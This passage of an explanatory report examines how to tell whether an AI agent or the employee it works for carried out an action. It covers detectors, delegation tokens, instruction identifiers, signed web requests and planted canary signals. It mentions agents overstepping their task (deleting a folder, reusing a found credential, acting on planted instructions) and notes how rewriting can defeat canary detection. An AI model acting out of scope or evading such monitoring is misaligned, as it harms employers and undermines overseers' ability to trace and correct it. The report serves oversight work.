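Both studies worked under favourable conditions. Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on the same seven agents they had trained it on. Choudhary and colleagues used one agent with one automation tool. The people in their data solved CAPTCHA puzzles, but the agent filled in forms and read pages, so part of the difference between people and agent may come from the task. Both methods also require the web page to record keyboard and mouse events as they happen, so the employer can't apply them afterwards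 unless the company's issue tracker was already recording those events.

The laptop's lock status may be a simpler clue to how the deletion happened. If the screen was locked when the command ran, Dana wasn't typing it at that moment, but she could have scheduled it earlier or told the agent to run it.

The pattern of commands and connections is less informative. Canale and Soulis illustrate this with a "behavioural twin", an ordinary script that does exactly what an agent does but connects to a service with no AI behind it. A detector that looks only at processes and connections has to flag both the agent and its twin, or neither. Canale and Soulis tested two simple rules of this kind, and both flagged every twin. Their own detector flagged none, because it also checks whether the service belongs to a known AI provider. More detailed timing data might separate real agents from real scripts,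 but they did not test that.

Horikawa and colleagues removed the agent markers from 2.7 million commits, 5.9% of which came from agents, and tested whether software could still identify the agents' commits. The best detector found 49.7% of them, but only 33.2% of the commits it flagged were by agents. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted commits without a recognised marker as human, and agents may have written some of them.

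The detectors distinguished agents' commits from people's mostly by the length of the message and the size of the change. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's message in the same project. One detector gave a Claude Code commit a higher score than a person's 79% of the time overall, but only 54% of the time among commits of similar size. Chance would give 50%. A detector could therefore mistake an employee who writes long messages for an agent, or an agent instructed to be brief for an employee.

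Detectors can also become outdated. For Copilot, the same measure fell from 83% to 61% within ten months, as fewer of its commits carried a standard template.

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a far higher score, an F1 of 97.2%, but for a different task, identifying which of five agents had submitted a contribution. Every contribution in the test came from one of the five agents, so Dana's employer could use such a classifier only after ruling out Dana as the author.

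### What a flag is worth

Many of the flags on commits were wrong partly because people had made 16 times as many commits as agents had. The best detector wrongly flagged only about 6% of the human commits, but these false alarms still outnumbered the agent commits it found by two to one.

A much better detector still has this problem. Suppose agents perform 10% of the actions in a company's logs, and a detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of human actions. Out of 1,000 actions:

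1. Agents perform 100, and the detector flags 95 of them.
2. People perform 900, and the detector flags 18 of them.
3. The detector flags 113 actions in total, of which 18, or about 16%, are human.

The same detector gives very different results if agents do more or less of the work:

| Agents' share of all actions | Flagged actions that are human | Unflagged actions that are by agents |
|---|---|---|
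| 1% | 68% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 16% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2% | 5% |

A flag on the deletion would help Dana, because it would suggest that the agent did it. But if agents perform 10% of actions, an employer that cleared the employee every time an action was flagged would be wrong in about one in six of those cases.

The lack of a flag would count against her. At the same 10% share, agents took only 5 of the 887 unflagged actions, so the risk of wrongly accusing an employee seems low. But a company that logs a million actions a month would have 5,000 agent actions that look like employees' own. The risk also grows as agents take over more of the work.

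The company-wide share may be the wrong starting point for a particular case. If an agent was running on Dana's laptop while she was in a meeting, it may have issued nearly all of that hour's commands, so even an unflagged deletion could well be the agent's. If no agent was running, any command flagged as an agent's is a false alarm.

The 2% false-alarm rate also depends on people not trying to look like agents. An employee who plans to blame the agent can paste a command instead of typing it, or run it from a script, and a detector may flag such commands far more often. A process record that places the harness above the command is stronger evidence than a detector's flag, because it shows which program started the command.

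## Giving the agent its own identity and linking actions to instructions

The logs showed Dana's name because the agent used her credentials. If the agent had its own credential, the logs could identify both Dana, as the person the agent was working for, and the agent, as the software that acted. Standards for this already exist, and Dana's employer could apply them to its own systems before anything goes wrong. The company would still need another identifier to link each action to one of her instructions.

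### Naming the employee and the agent in one token

Many web services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's behalf without that person's password. The program gets an access token from a login server and presents it to the service. The token usually contains the name of the account it covers and the actions it permits.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define an extension, also known as RFC 8693, that lets a program trade the tokens it has for a new one. With this extension, the agent could update the company's issue tracker as follows:

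1. Dana logs in, and the login server issues a token that identifies her.
2. The agent logs in with its own credential and gets a token that identifies the agent.
3. The agent's harness sends both tokens to the login server and asks for a new token that works on the issue tracker. It can ask for only the permissions the task needs.
4. The login server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Dana. Her token can include a "may_act" field, which names an agent that has this right.
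5. The login server issues the new token, the harness presents it to the issue tracker, and the tracker can log both names.

The new token might contain these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "issue-tracker",
  "exp": 1796310000,
  "scope": "tickets.read tickets.write",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-7" }
}
```

The first four fields show which login server issued the token, which service should accept it, when it expires and what actions it permits. The "sub" field, short for subject, names Dana, whose rights the agent is using. The "act" field, short for actor, names the agent.

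Without the "act" field, this would be an impersonation token, and the issue tracker would treat the agent as Dana, even if the agent had identified itself to the login server when making the request. Jones and colleagues point out that a program must send its own token along with the user's to get a delegation token.

The login server can still limit an impersonation token to one service, a few permissions and a few minutes. An employer might therefore effectively limit the damage its agents can do and still have logs that don't show whether an agent or the employee acted.

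Sending both tokens doesn't guarantee an "act" field either, because the standard lets whoever runs the login server decide whether to include one. The standard also doesn't tie the new token to the old ones. If the company cancels Dana's login, the agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to cancel that too. This is a good reason to keep the expiry time short. The standard's sample tokens last a minute in one case and an hour in another.

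### Chains of agents

Suppose the coding agent hands part of the repair to a second agent that runs tests. The test agent can exchange the token it receives for one of its own, and the login server can put the earlier "act" field inside the new one:

```
"sub": "dana",
"act": {
  "sub": "test-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-7" }
}
```

The outermost "act" field names the agent acting now, and the most deeply nested one names the earliest agent. In this example, the test agent is acting, the coding agent passed it the work, and both are working for Dana.

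The nested names of earlier actors help an investigator, but under the standard they are "informational only". When deciding what to allow, the service that receives the token may consider only the token's main fields and the current actor. Even if the company had barred the coding agent from closing tickets, the tracker would still have to accept the test agent's request to close one.

The chain can also be incomplete. The standard doesn't define how login servers should preserve and check it over several exchanges, so one server may drop a name that another included. A token with a missing name looks the same as a token from a shorter chain. Even a complete chain lists only the agents involved, not what each asked the next to do.

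### A separate account on the laptop

OAuth tokens don't help with commands on Dana's laptop, because the operating system checks user accounts instead. The local equivalent is to give the agent its own user account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, suggests running local agents in a hardened harness or a tightly controlled container.

Suppose Dana's employer creates an account for the coding agent with the user ID 1001. The account can open the source code but not the shared customer folder. Dana starts the agent from her own session with a command that switches to this account. Switching accounts on Linux changes the user ID but leaves the login ID alone, so the audit event for a command would look like this:

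| Field | Agent under Dana's account | Agent under its own account |
|---|---|---|
| uid (account the command runs under) | 1000 (Dana) | 1001 (agent) |
| auid (account that first logged in) | 1000 (Dana) | 1000 (Dana) |

One event now identifies both the employee and the agent, much as the "sub" and "act" fields do in a token. The separate account would also have prevented the damage, because the operating system would have blocked the agent from deleting a folder that its account couldn't open.

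If a background service starts the agent, the login ID is -1 and the event names only the agent. The company then needs another record to connect the agent's work to Dana.

A separate account has two weaknesses as evidence. If Dana can start programs under the agent's account, she can type commands there too, and they will carry the agent's user ID. The account also affects only the laptop's records, so if the agent can still read Dana's cloud key, it can delete the cloud copy of the folder in her name.

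A container can restrict the agent in a similar way. Logs sometimes match a user ID inside a container to an employee outside it, so the agent's ID should be a number that no employee has.

### The state of the standards

Token exchange is an established internet standard, but the industry has not settled on how to use it for AI agents. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that existing standards offer the "act" field but no consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token. He drafted rules to fix this in April 2026, but they are one person's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes such standards, and the first version was due to expire on 1 November 2026.

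NIST lists other work in progress. The Transaction Tokens proposal would pass details of what someone authorised along a chain of people and agents, and aims to narrow the permissions at each step. Another proposal, WIMSE, concerns identities for software that works across several systems.

NIST's own project is still at an early stage. Its concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for a conference talk, Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The notice, for a session on 10 November 2026, refers to a planned demonstration. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was more tentative that month, describing a "potential" project and inviting further comments. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which has replaced "AI" in the page's title.)

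The intended result is a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. Booth and colleagues limit the first phase to agents inside an organisation and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. Such a guide could help Dana's employer set up its issue tracker, but would not help the supplier recognise other companies' agents on its portal.

What an agent's identity should cover is also unsettled. SPIFFE, one of the standards NIST is considering, gives each running piece of software an identity that other systems can verify. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, note that SPIFFE can confirm which container is running but not which model. An agent could therefore keep the name "coding-agent-7" after the company switches it to a model that oversteps more often. Ramil and colleagues propose adding a fingerprint of the model to the agent's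 identity. A cheaper option is to log the model's name and version with each task, although the employer would have to trust the vendor's label.

### Where the agent's name gets lost

An agent with its own identity appears by name in the log only if it uses that identity and the receiving service records it. The table shows the possible results when the agent acts for Dana or she acts herself.

| What happens | Name or names in the service's log |
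|---|---|
| The agent uses a delegation token, and the service records both fields | Dana and the agent |
| The agent uses a delegation token, but the service ignores the "act" field | Dana |
| The agent works in a browser where Dana is logged in | Dana |
| The agent uses a colleague's key that it found | The colleague |
| Dana copies the agent's token and uses it herself | Dana and the agent |

An agent that works in Dana's browser uses her session and never requests a token. To avoid this, the company could give the agent its own browser profile and its own account on the issue tracker. This is harder on outside websites, which may not offer accounts for agents.

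An employer can easily overlook that a service ignores the "act" field, because requests still succeed. The service finds Dana's account in the "sub" field, checks the account's permissions and carries out the request. The employer can test for this in advance by having the agent change an unimportant ticket and then checking whether the agent's name appears in the log.

Giving the agent its own credential doesn't stop it from using others. The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, and NIST warns that even agents with strictly limited permissions may look for abandoned credentials. An agent's tools can also ask the user for more information during a task, and an employee might answer with a password. The Model Context Protocol, which includes this feature, warns against using it for sensitive information. An employer therefore has to give the agent a new credential and also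 remove stray ones from the places the agent can read.

In the table's last row, the error is reversed, and the log attributes Dana's own request to the agent. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. If Dana wanted to blame the agent, she could copy its token and send the request herself. A standard called DPoP makes this harder by tying the token to a secret key, so a copied token is useless without the key. It gives less protection if Dana can also use the key, for example because it is stored under her account.

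### One set of logs, two possible explanations

Suppose the company has solved all of these problems, and every record names both Dana and the coding agent. On another day, Dana gives the agent two instructions at about the same time. She asks it to post a summary of the sales figures in the team's Slack channel and to update the project plan on Google Drive. The records of both jobs contain the same two names, so the names can't show which instruction an action belonged to.

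Linking actions to instructions matters because an action is only in or out of scope relative to an instruction. Posting in Slack is in scope if it is part of the sales summary task, but out of scope if the agent did it while updating the plan.

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, show that ordinary logs can't settle this in general. Their example has six actions in Drive, Slack and Confluence, a tool for shared documents. The records also include traces, which link actions that belong to the same chain of requests between programs. The table adds two ways of assigning the six actions to Dana's instructions:

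| Action | Trace | Assignment 1 | Assignment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a Drive file | A | Sales summary | Sales summary |
| 2. Read Slack messages | B | Project plan | Sales summary |
| 3. Read another Drive file | A | Sales summary | Project plan |
| 4. Read a Confluence page | B | Project plan | Project plan |
| 5. Post in Slack | B | Project plan | Sales summary |
| 6. Write to a Drive file | A | Sales summary | Project plan |

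Assignment 1 groups actions by trace, while assignment 2 groups actions from different traces together. Under assignment 1, the agent posted in Slack while updating the plan and changed a Drive file while preparing the summary, and Dana could object to both actions. Under assignment 2, every action fits its instruction. The logs and traces are the same in both cases.

Assignment 2 is not the one that Mishra and Sharad use. They compare a division by trace with a division by tool, but in their example these turn out to be identical, because trace A contains all the Drive actions and nothing else. The slip doesn't affect their general proof, which is short:

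1. Take any set of at least two recorded actions, with their traces and details such as the account, time and file. Assume that none of these records depends on which instruction an action belonged to.
2. Assign some of the actions to one instruction and the rest to another.
3. Now choose a different division. By the assumption in step 1, the records stay the same.
4. Two different assignments therefore fit the same records, so the records alone can't identify the true one.

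For six actions and two instructions, with at least one action each, 62 assignments fit (2<sup>6</sup> − 2).

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so its importance in practice depends on how often the assumption holds. If the agent had only one instruction, as in the case of the failing test, there is no need to divide its actions among instructions. If it finished one job before starting the next, the time of each action would identify the job it belonged to.

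An investigator who knew the two instructions would probably choose assignment 2 because it explains every action. That choice assumes that the agent did what Dana asked, which is the point in dispute. An investigator who reasoned this way would tend to explain away an out-of-scope action by matching it to whichever instruction could justify it.

A session or task number can link an agent's actions to an instruction in simple cases, but Mishra and Sharad give three reasons why it can fail. Sub-agents running on other systems may start their own sessions, retries may create several sessions for one instruction, and a plain session number doesn't show which session led to another.

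### An identifier for each instruction

Their remedy is to record the link between action and instruction when the action happens. They place a gateway, a program that relays requests, between the agent and its tools. The gateway does four things:

1. When Dana gives an instruction, it creates an identifier and links it to her login.
2. It adds that identifier to the record of every tool call the agent makes under the instruction.
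3. If the agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's actions carry the same identifier or a new one that points back to it. A search for the original instruction then finds the sub-agent's actions too.
4. If a tool call arrives without an identifier, the gateway marks it as unknown, so that nobody mistakes a gap in the records for an action without an instruction.

The gateway creates the identifiers because an agent could attach the wrong one, either by mistake or because of a planted instruction. The gateway also records the user, agent, tool, action and time, but it doesn't need to read prompts or file contents, which protects confidential material. The identifier therefore leads only to an instruction's number, so the company has to keep the instruction's text somewhere else.

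The method has two practical limits. The gateway handles tool calls but has no access to the model's reasoning, so the harness has to keep instructions apart, for example in separate sessions. If Dana types both requests into one conversation, the gateway can't reliably link the next call to the right one. A single tool call can also start a script that changes hundreds of files, and the gateway may record only that the script ran.

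Mishra and Sharad tested how well investigators could link actions to instructions without the identifier. They simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents and ran each of three types of job 3,000 times. When the agent worked on several parts of a job in parallel, grouping actions by trace recovered a median of only 6% of an instruction's actions, and one instruction typically produced 35 disconnected groups. When the agent often retried failed steps, the median was 4%, and one instruction typically produced 55 groups. When several agents cooperated on a job, however, the simulated traces happened to match the instructions, and the median was 100%.

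A method that also grouped actions by time reached a median of 100% for all three types of job. But this score falls only when a method misses actions, so a method that put every action in the company into one group would also score 100%.

The gateway scored perfectly for the actions that passed through it, but only because the simulation gave it the correct identifiers. The results therefore show how badly the alternatives can do under difficult conditions that Mishra and Sharad chose, but not how well the gateway would work in a real company.

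In a separate test with real tool calls, each record grew from 341 to 588 bytes, and the gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. The two researchers expect this overhead to rise in larger deployments. Both work for Splunk, a Cisco company that sells software for analysing logs.

### What the identifier can't explain

Dana's employer would learn more about the price lists if it had routed the agent's browser actions through such a gateway. There are three possibilities:

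- The download carries the identifier of the test repair. The agent did it while working on that task.
- The download carries a different identifier. The employer can look up that instruction and see whether Dana asked for the price lists.
- The gateway has no record of the download. Dana may have done it by hand, or the agent may have reached the portal by a route that bypassed the gateway.

In the first case, the identifier does not show why the agent downloaded the lists. It would be the same whether the agent had read Dana's request too broadly or followed an instruction planted in the source code. Mishra and Sharad state explicitly that their system attributes an action to the instruction under which it happened, whether or not the user intended the action, and leaves the question of intent to others.

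An investigator can still use the records to decide where to look. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a summary of the quarter's sales. The agent reads the sales file, searches the customer database, opens a table of employees' pay, and then shares a detailed breakdown in a large Slack channel. All four actions have the same identifier. A simple program could flag the last two because the agent moved on to a more sensitive kind of file and then shared something, without any new approval from the user. The flag would be a reason to read the transcript, since the agent might have had a good reason to open the pay table or might have been following a planted instruction.

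Approvals do not reliably show intent either. Even if the log shows that Dana approved the download, she may have clicked "allow" without reading the request. NIST compares this to a known attack in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one just to make them stop. Frequent requests from an agent can have the same effect, so an approval is weaker evidence that the employee agreed to the action.

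### Measuring how much of the chain a record preserves

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how well a record connects actions to the people behind them. An employer could use these measures to compare logging systems. Both use the chain of responsibility for an action, which runs from whatever carried it out back through any agents to the person who gave the instruction.

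*Attribution completeness* is the share of relevant actions for which the record preserves the whole chain. *Attribution chain depth* is the average number of links that the record preserves, counting from the action and stopping at the first gap:

- completeness = actions with a complete chain ÷ all relevant actions
- depth = total links recovered before the first gap ÷ all relevant actions

The following example returns to the failing test, but with the test agent from earlier carrying out the deletion:

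| Action | True chain | Links in the record | Links that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the test | Shell, coding agent, Dana | All | 3 of 3 |
| Commit the repair | Shell, coding agent, Dana | All | 3 of 3 |
| Delete the folder | Shell, test agent, coding agent, Dana | Shell, test agent, Dana | 2 of 4 |
| Update the ticket | Browser, coding agent, Dana | Browser, Dana | 1 of 3 |

The record preserves the whole chain for two of the four actions, so completeness is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. Depth is (3 + 3 + 2 + 1) ÷ 4, or 2.25 links, compared with a true average of 3.25.

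The record of the ticket update includes Dana's name, but the name gets no credit because the agent is missing from the chain before her. This rule is sensible because otherwise a log that listed Dana for every action would get credit for attributing the agent's actions to her.

Depth alone can mislead. A system that recovers five links of every six-link chain has a depth of 5 but a completeness of zero, while a system whose chains have two links, all of them recovered, has a depth of 2 and a completeness of 100%. An employer should look at completeness first, then use depth to see how far the incomplete records go.

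Both measures also require knowing the true chain, so a company can calculate them in a test where it sets the tasks itself, but not for a real incident that it is still trying to explain.

Nian and colleagues don't calculate either measure for any system. They report three other experiments, all with tools that they developed themselves:

- A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, 64% of which involved tools that accepted unchecked input from the model. These are at most indirect evidence of poor attribution.
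- A program that checks each tool call before it runs blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. It recorded what carried out the action and in which session, but not the full chain behind it.
- A third method hides a statistical signal in the text that each agent writes, so that an investigator can later work out which agent wrote which part. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. After the researchers had stripped out all the agents' names, it still identified the right agent in 22% to 24% of cases, compared with at most 4% for other methods.

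The second experiment is the most relevant to Dana's employer. It suggests that recording tool calls in detail would hardly slow the agent, since it adds a few milliseconds and the model itself takes seconds to respond. But even this purpose-built tool lost part of the chain. The third method applies to text, so it could help show which agent drafted a report, but not which agent deleted a folder.

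### Recording authority as well as identity

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a more detailed record of each action, with six parts: the chain of people and agents behind the action, the agent that chose it, the agent that carried it out, the tool, the authority under which it happened, and the rules the system checked, with their results.

Logging the agent that chose an action separately from the agent that carried it out would be useful if the coding agent decided to delete the folder and the test agent ran the command. A log with a single agent field would record only the test agent.

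In this design, an agent may do only what everyone in the chain is permitted to do. Dana may delete the customer folder, but if the company has authorised the coding agent to change only source code, no agent working under it may delete the folder. Passing work to another agent can therefore narrow the permissions but never widen them. In token exchange, by contrast, a service must ignore the earlier agents when it decides what to allow.

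Besanson also describes "attribution dilution", where each record in a long chain of agents may correctly name the agent that acted, yet nobody can easily see how the action relates to the person at the start. He would keep the records as a tree, with each agent's actions attached to the task it received, and would not let a supervising agent replace the records with a summary such as "the agent decided X".

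Besanson uses the term "attribution completeness" for a different test, which a record passes if its chain is not empty and the permissions in it overlap. The deletion record in the example above omits the coding agent, so it is incomplete by Nian and colleagues' measure, but it could still pass Besanson's test. A vendor that claims "complete attribution" could be referring to either test.

The three kinds of record compare as follows:

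| | Token with "act" field | Mishra and Sharad's gateway | Besanson's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent that acted | Yes | Yes | Yes, and separately the agent that chose the action |
| Earlier agents | Sometimes, for information only | Yes, through linked identifiers | Yes, and they limit the permissions |
| Instruction | No | Yes, by identifier | No identifier, but the tree includes the task passed to each agent |
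| Rules checked | No | No | Yes |
| Reason the model chose the action | No | No | No |

A company could combine them, for example by adding an instruction identifier to Besanson's record. He tested his design on a simulated purchasing task, where it prevented every violation of the strict rules as long as the checks were accurate. This result supports the rule checks more than the attribution record, which nobody has yet tested in a real dispute.

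All three also depend on the action passing through software that the company controls or has configured, and the supplier's portal is neither.

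## Tracing web requests back to the agent's owner

The supplier cannot look at Dana's laptop or at her employer's logs. It has only what reached its portal, and a web request carries little information about who or what started it. If the agent downloaded the price lists in Dana's browser, the portal's record would contain three clues:

| Part of the request | What the portal records | Why it doesn't separate Dana from the agent |
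|---|---|---|
| Network address | The connection at Dana's office or home | She and the agent use the same laptop |
| Cookie | Dana's login session | Her browser attaches it to every request to the portal |
| User-agent string | An ordinary version of Chrome | The browser sends the same text whoever controls it |

A user-agent string is a line of text that gives the name and version of the program making the request. It and the other two clues identify Dana's account but not the agent. None of them contains the instruction, because it never reached the portal.

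The same is true of browsers with a built-in agent. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reports that Perplexity's Comet appears to request pages from the user's own computer, so a website records the user's home IP address. In a later report, TollBit says such browsers are indistinguishable from people in site logs. TollBit has a stake in the issue, since it helps publishers charge AI companies for access and wants agents to be required to identify themselves, but its observation follows from how browsers work.

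A supplier whose portal recorded typing and mouse movements might recognise that an agent had visited, but still wouldn't know whose agent it was or what its task had been.

### Agents that identify themselves

An honest user-agent string is the simplest form of disclosure. No Hacks lists ChatGPT-User, Claude-User, Perplexity-User and Google-Agent as names that vendors use when their software fetches a page at a person's request. It lists Microsoft's Copilot Actions among the visitors that don't identify themselves.

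Any program can send any of these names, so a careful site also checks whether the request came from one of the vendor's published network addresses. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that this is unreliable too, because many agents run on rented cloud servers whose addresses belong to someone else. The two engineers, from Cloudflare and Google, propose a cryptographic signature instead. Their protocol, known as Web Bot Auth, works as follows:

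1. The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address.
2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to create a signature. It sends the signature along with the address of the public key.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it has stored.
4. The website checks the signature against the public key. If they match, someone who holds the private key signed the request.

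The website never has the private key, so its operator can't forge a signature and blame the agent. This makes a signed request better evidence than a name in a log.

But Meunier and Major state that the signature doesn't show who operates the agent or whether anyone authorised the request, and they leave the identity of human users out of the protocol. They also advise against tying a key to a particular person, because websites could then track that person. A signature from ChatGPT's agent would therefore point the supplier to OpenAI, not to Dana. If the agent had also logged in to Dana's account, the portal would have both names, much as it would with a delegation token.

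The signature may not cover the address of the page that the agent requested, either, because only the website's name is required. Anyone who copies a signature without the page's address can use it for other pages on that site until it expires. The sample in the draft lasts 11,111 seconds, or about three hours, and the recommended maximum is 24 hours. To prove later that the agent had asked for the price lists, the supplier would need a signature that covered their address. It would also have to keep a copy of the public key, since operators replace their keys and remove the old ones.

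Several large companies have begun to sign requests. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* gives the address where OpenAI publishes that agent's keys. According to CHEQ, which sells bot-detection software, Shopify announced in May 2026 that it signs requests from its bots and agents, and Google began signing requests from its crawlers in June. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* describes tests with some AI agents that run on Google's infrastructure. The protocol is still a draft, which an internet standards working group had taken up by September 2026.

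These agents mostly run in browsers on company servers. Signing is harder for an agent in Dana's own browser, because either her laptop must store the private key, which she could then copy, or each request must go through the vendor first.

An agent's maker may also prefer not to disclose that its requests come from an agent. Websites that recognise agents can block them, slow them down or show them different content, which makes the product worse for the maker's customers. Some pages display properly only in a familiar browser, so the agent may have to present itself as Chrome. But disclosure can also benefit the maker, since Shopify gives agents with signatures higher request limits. Whether Perplexity's agent had to identify itself became an issue in Amazon's lawsuit against the company.

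A website can require requests to be signed. But if it accepts an unsigned request, the missing signature is not evidence that a person sent it, since most web requests are unsigned.

### Planting a signal for the vendor to find

When an agent doesn't identify itself, the evidence is split between two companies. The supplier knows what happened on its portal, and the model's vendor may have a log of every call to the model and the account that made it, but neither can match its records to the other's. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking the two sets of records with a "canary", a distinctive signal that someone plants in content the agent will read.

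Suppose the downloads from Dana's account continue after the supplier has complained. The protocol would then work like this:

1. The supplier reports the downloads to an authorised party, such as a law-enforcement agency or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authorised party places a signal where the agent will probably read it, for example an unusual reference code at the top of the price list. A monitor on the page records the time of each visit.
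3. The authorised party sends the code to each participating vendor, with a narrow time window around the visit.
4. Each vendor searches the model inputs of every session that was active in that window.
5. If a session contains the code, the vendor looks up the account. It can warn, slow down or suspend the account, or pass the result to the authorised party for an investigation or legal proceedings.

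This works because the harness sends the model what the agent reads. If Dana opened the page herself, the code would normally not appear in any vendor's log. A match is therefore good evidence that an agent was involved. The lack of a match is weaker evidence that Dana opened the page herself, because the agent may have saved the file without reading it, or its vendor may not take part.

The second step is easier when the agent accepts messages, as a telephone or support agent does, because the authorised party can put the signal directly into the conversation. If the agent browses the web, the authorised party has to guess where it will go next. If the guess is wrong, the search finds nothing, but it doesn't incriminate anyone else.

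### Exact strings and signals carried by meaning

An exact string, such as a random reference code, is easy to plant and very unlikely to appear elsewhere by chance. But it has to reach the model unchanged. Some agents summarise a page before passing it to the model, and a voice agent may transcribe a code incorrectly. Someone who wants to stay hidden can also run a program that rewrites everything before it reaches the vendor.

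Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested signals based on meaning, such as a page's purpose and layout or a caller's mood. These can survive rewording, but a single property isn't unique. Many callers are angry, for example. So the authorised party secretly chooses several properties from a long list, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of them.

For conversations, the authorised party chose five properties from a list of 30, which allows 142,506 possible combinations. If three of the five are enough for a match, someone trying to escape detection has to remove at least three without knowing which five they are. Assuming the vendor's detector makes no mistakes, removing a fixed set of 15 properties from every message would work half the time. To be certain of escaping, the person would have to remove 28 of the 30, and each removal can take away information the agent needs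 for its task.

Dana's employer has no reason to disguise its agent, so an exact string would normally be enough. The more elaborate signals are meant for detecting people who use agents for fraud or hacking and expect someone to look for them.

### Detection rates and false matches

The researchers ran tests in three settings:

- **Conversations.** They generated 200,000 artificial conversations of twelve turns each and planted signals in the human side of some of them.
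- **Web pages.** They planted signals in 10,000 pages from a public archive of the web and compared them with about 200,000 unaltered pages.
- **Hacking exercises.** An agent tried to break into 15 practice websites, and the websites' responses contained the signals.

Searching for exact strings worked almost perfectly as long as the strings reached the model. The search found every code planted in a conversation or in a practice website's responses. On ordinary web pages, the result depended on how the agent processed the page. When a language model extracted the content first, the eight most durable of the 30 codes each survived more than 60% of the time. In the hacking exercises, codes in visible text and filenames survived filtering better than codes in hidden parts of the page.

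Signals carried by meaning were less reliable. The table shows results with five planted properties. "Reworded" means a program paraphrased everything the agent read, and "targeted" means the program knew the full list of properties and rewrote each one it found.

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Found, unaltered | Found, reworded | Found, targeted | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
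| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting nearly defeated the method in conversations, where each property appears in only a few places. In a separate test with nine planted properties, the rewriting also removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from the messages, details that a scammer's agent might need.

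The false matches are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the result as evidence. If 10,000 sessions are active in the time window, a false-match rate of 1.5% produces about 150 wrong sessions alongside the right one, and a rate of 10.6% produces about 1,060. Requiring six of nine planted properties for a match cut the false-match rate in conversations to 0.2%, or about 20 wrong sessions, but the search then found only 79% of the marked conversations. A match therefore gives investigators a list of accounts to check but doesn't establish which one was responsible.

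The detection rates may also be too favourable. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more data. The false-match rate for hacking exercises comes from only 150 sessions.

How long a search takes depends mainly on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the vendor's whole log. In a benchmark with 2,000 to 13,000 documents, the time to find an exact string grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching the text in the tokenised form that vendors already store was about twice as fast as searching it character by character. These results are encouraging, but a large vendor could have far more sessions in a window, so they don't establish how long a search would take in practice. Searching by meaning takes more computation, because a classifier has to score every session.

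### Where the search stops

The method works only for agents whose model runs on a vendor's servers. If an employee runs an open model on her own computer, no vendor has a log to search.

The agent also has to be still active when the signal is planted, and the supplier noticed Dana's downloads a few days late, when the visit was already over. But Chocron and colleagues count any sufficiently long passage as a signal if it is unique within the time window, so a supplier could routinely put a different reference code in every copy of its price lists. A vendor could then search its log for the code afterwards, provided that the agent had read the list and the vendor had kept the log.

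Even a successful search identifies only an account. If Dana's employer has one account for all its engineers, the search leads to the company, which then needs its own records to identify Dana. Some agent products use another company's model, as Cursor did with Claude in the PocketOS case, and the account with the model vendor may then belong to the product's maker rather than to Dana's employer.

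The matching session would normally include Dana's request as well as a name, so the vendor's log might show whether the instruction to get the price lists came from her or was planted. The protocol doesn't give the supplier access to that text, so the supplier would need the vendor's cooperation or a legal order to obtain it.

### Privacy and misuse

To find one agent, the vendor has to search the sessions of every customer who was active at the time. It also has to keep their prompts, linked to their accounts, long enough to search them. Customers who chose a vendor because it deletes prompts quickly would lose that protection.

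People could also use the method to find out who reads a page. A company could mark a page about its own misconduct, wait for a journalist's agent to read it, and ask vendors to identify the account. The time window doesn't prevent this, because the company would know exactly when the agent visited.

Chocron and colleagues propose safeguards. Vendors would accept requests only from authorised parties with a legitimate reason, limit the number of requests and keep a record for audits. The vendor would run the search internally, so the authorised party wouldn't receive the content of unrelated sessions. Before anyone acted on a match, the vendor would review it through its abuse process or a legal process, with a stricter threshold where a mistake would do more harm.

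The definition of an authorised party includes platform abuse teams and infrastructure providers as well as the police, and a company in one of these roles may have its own interest in learning who owns the agent. The vendor would also keep each request secret from the account holder, which stops a criminal from reacting but leaves a wrongly matched customer unable to object. Notifying account holders after the investigation would reduce this problem, but the proposed safeguards don't require it.

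### Hugging Face and Medicare

Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents in 2026 show what happens without a working method of this kind. Both agents were running inside OpenAI rather than for an employee of another company, but the organisations they broke into were in much the same position as Dana's supplier.

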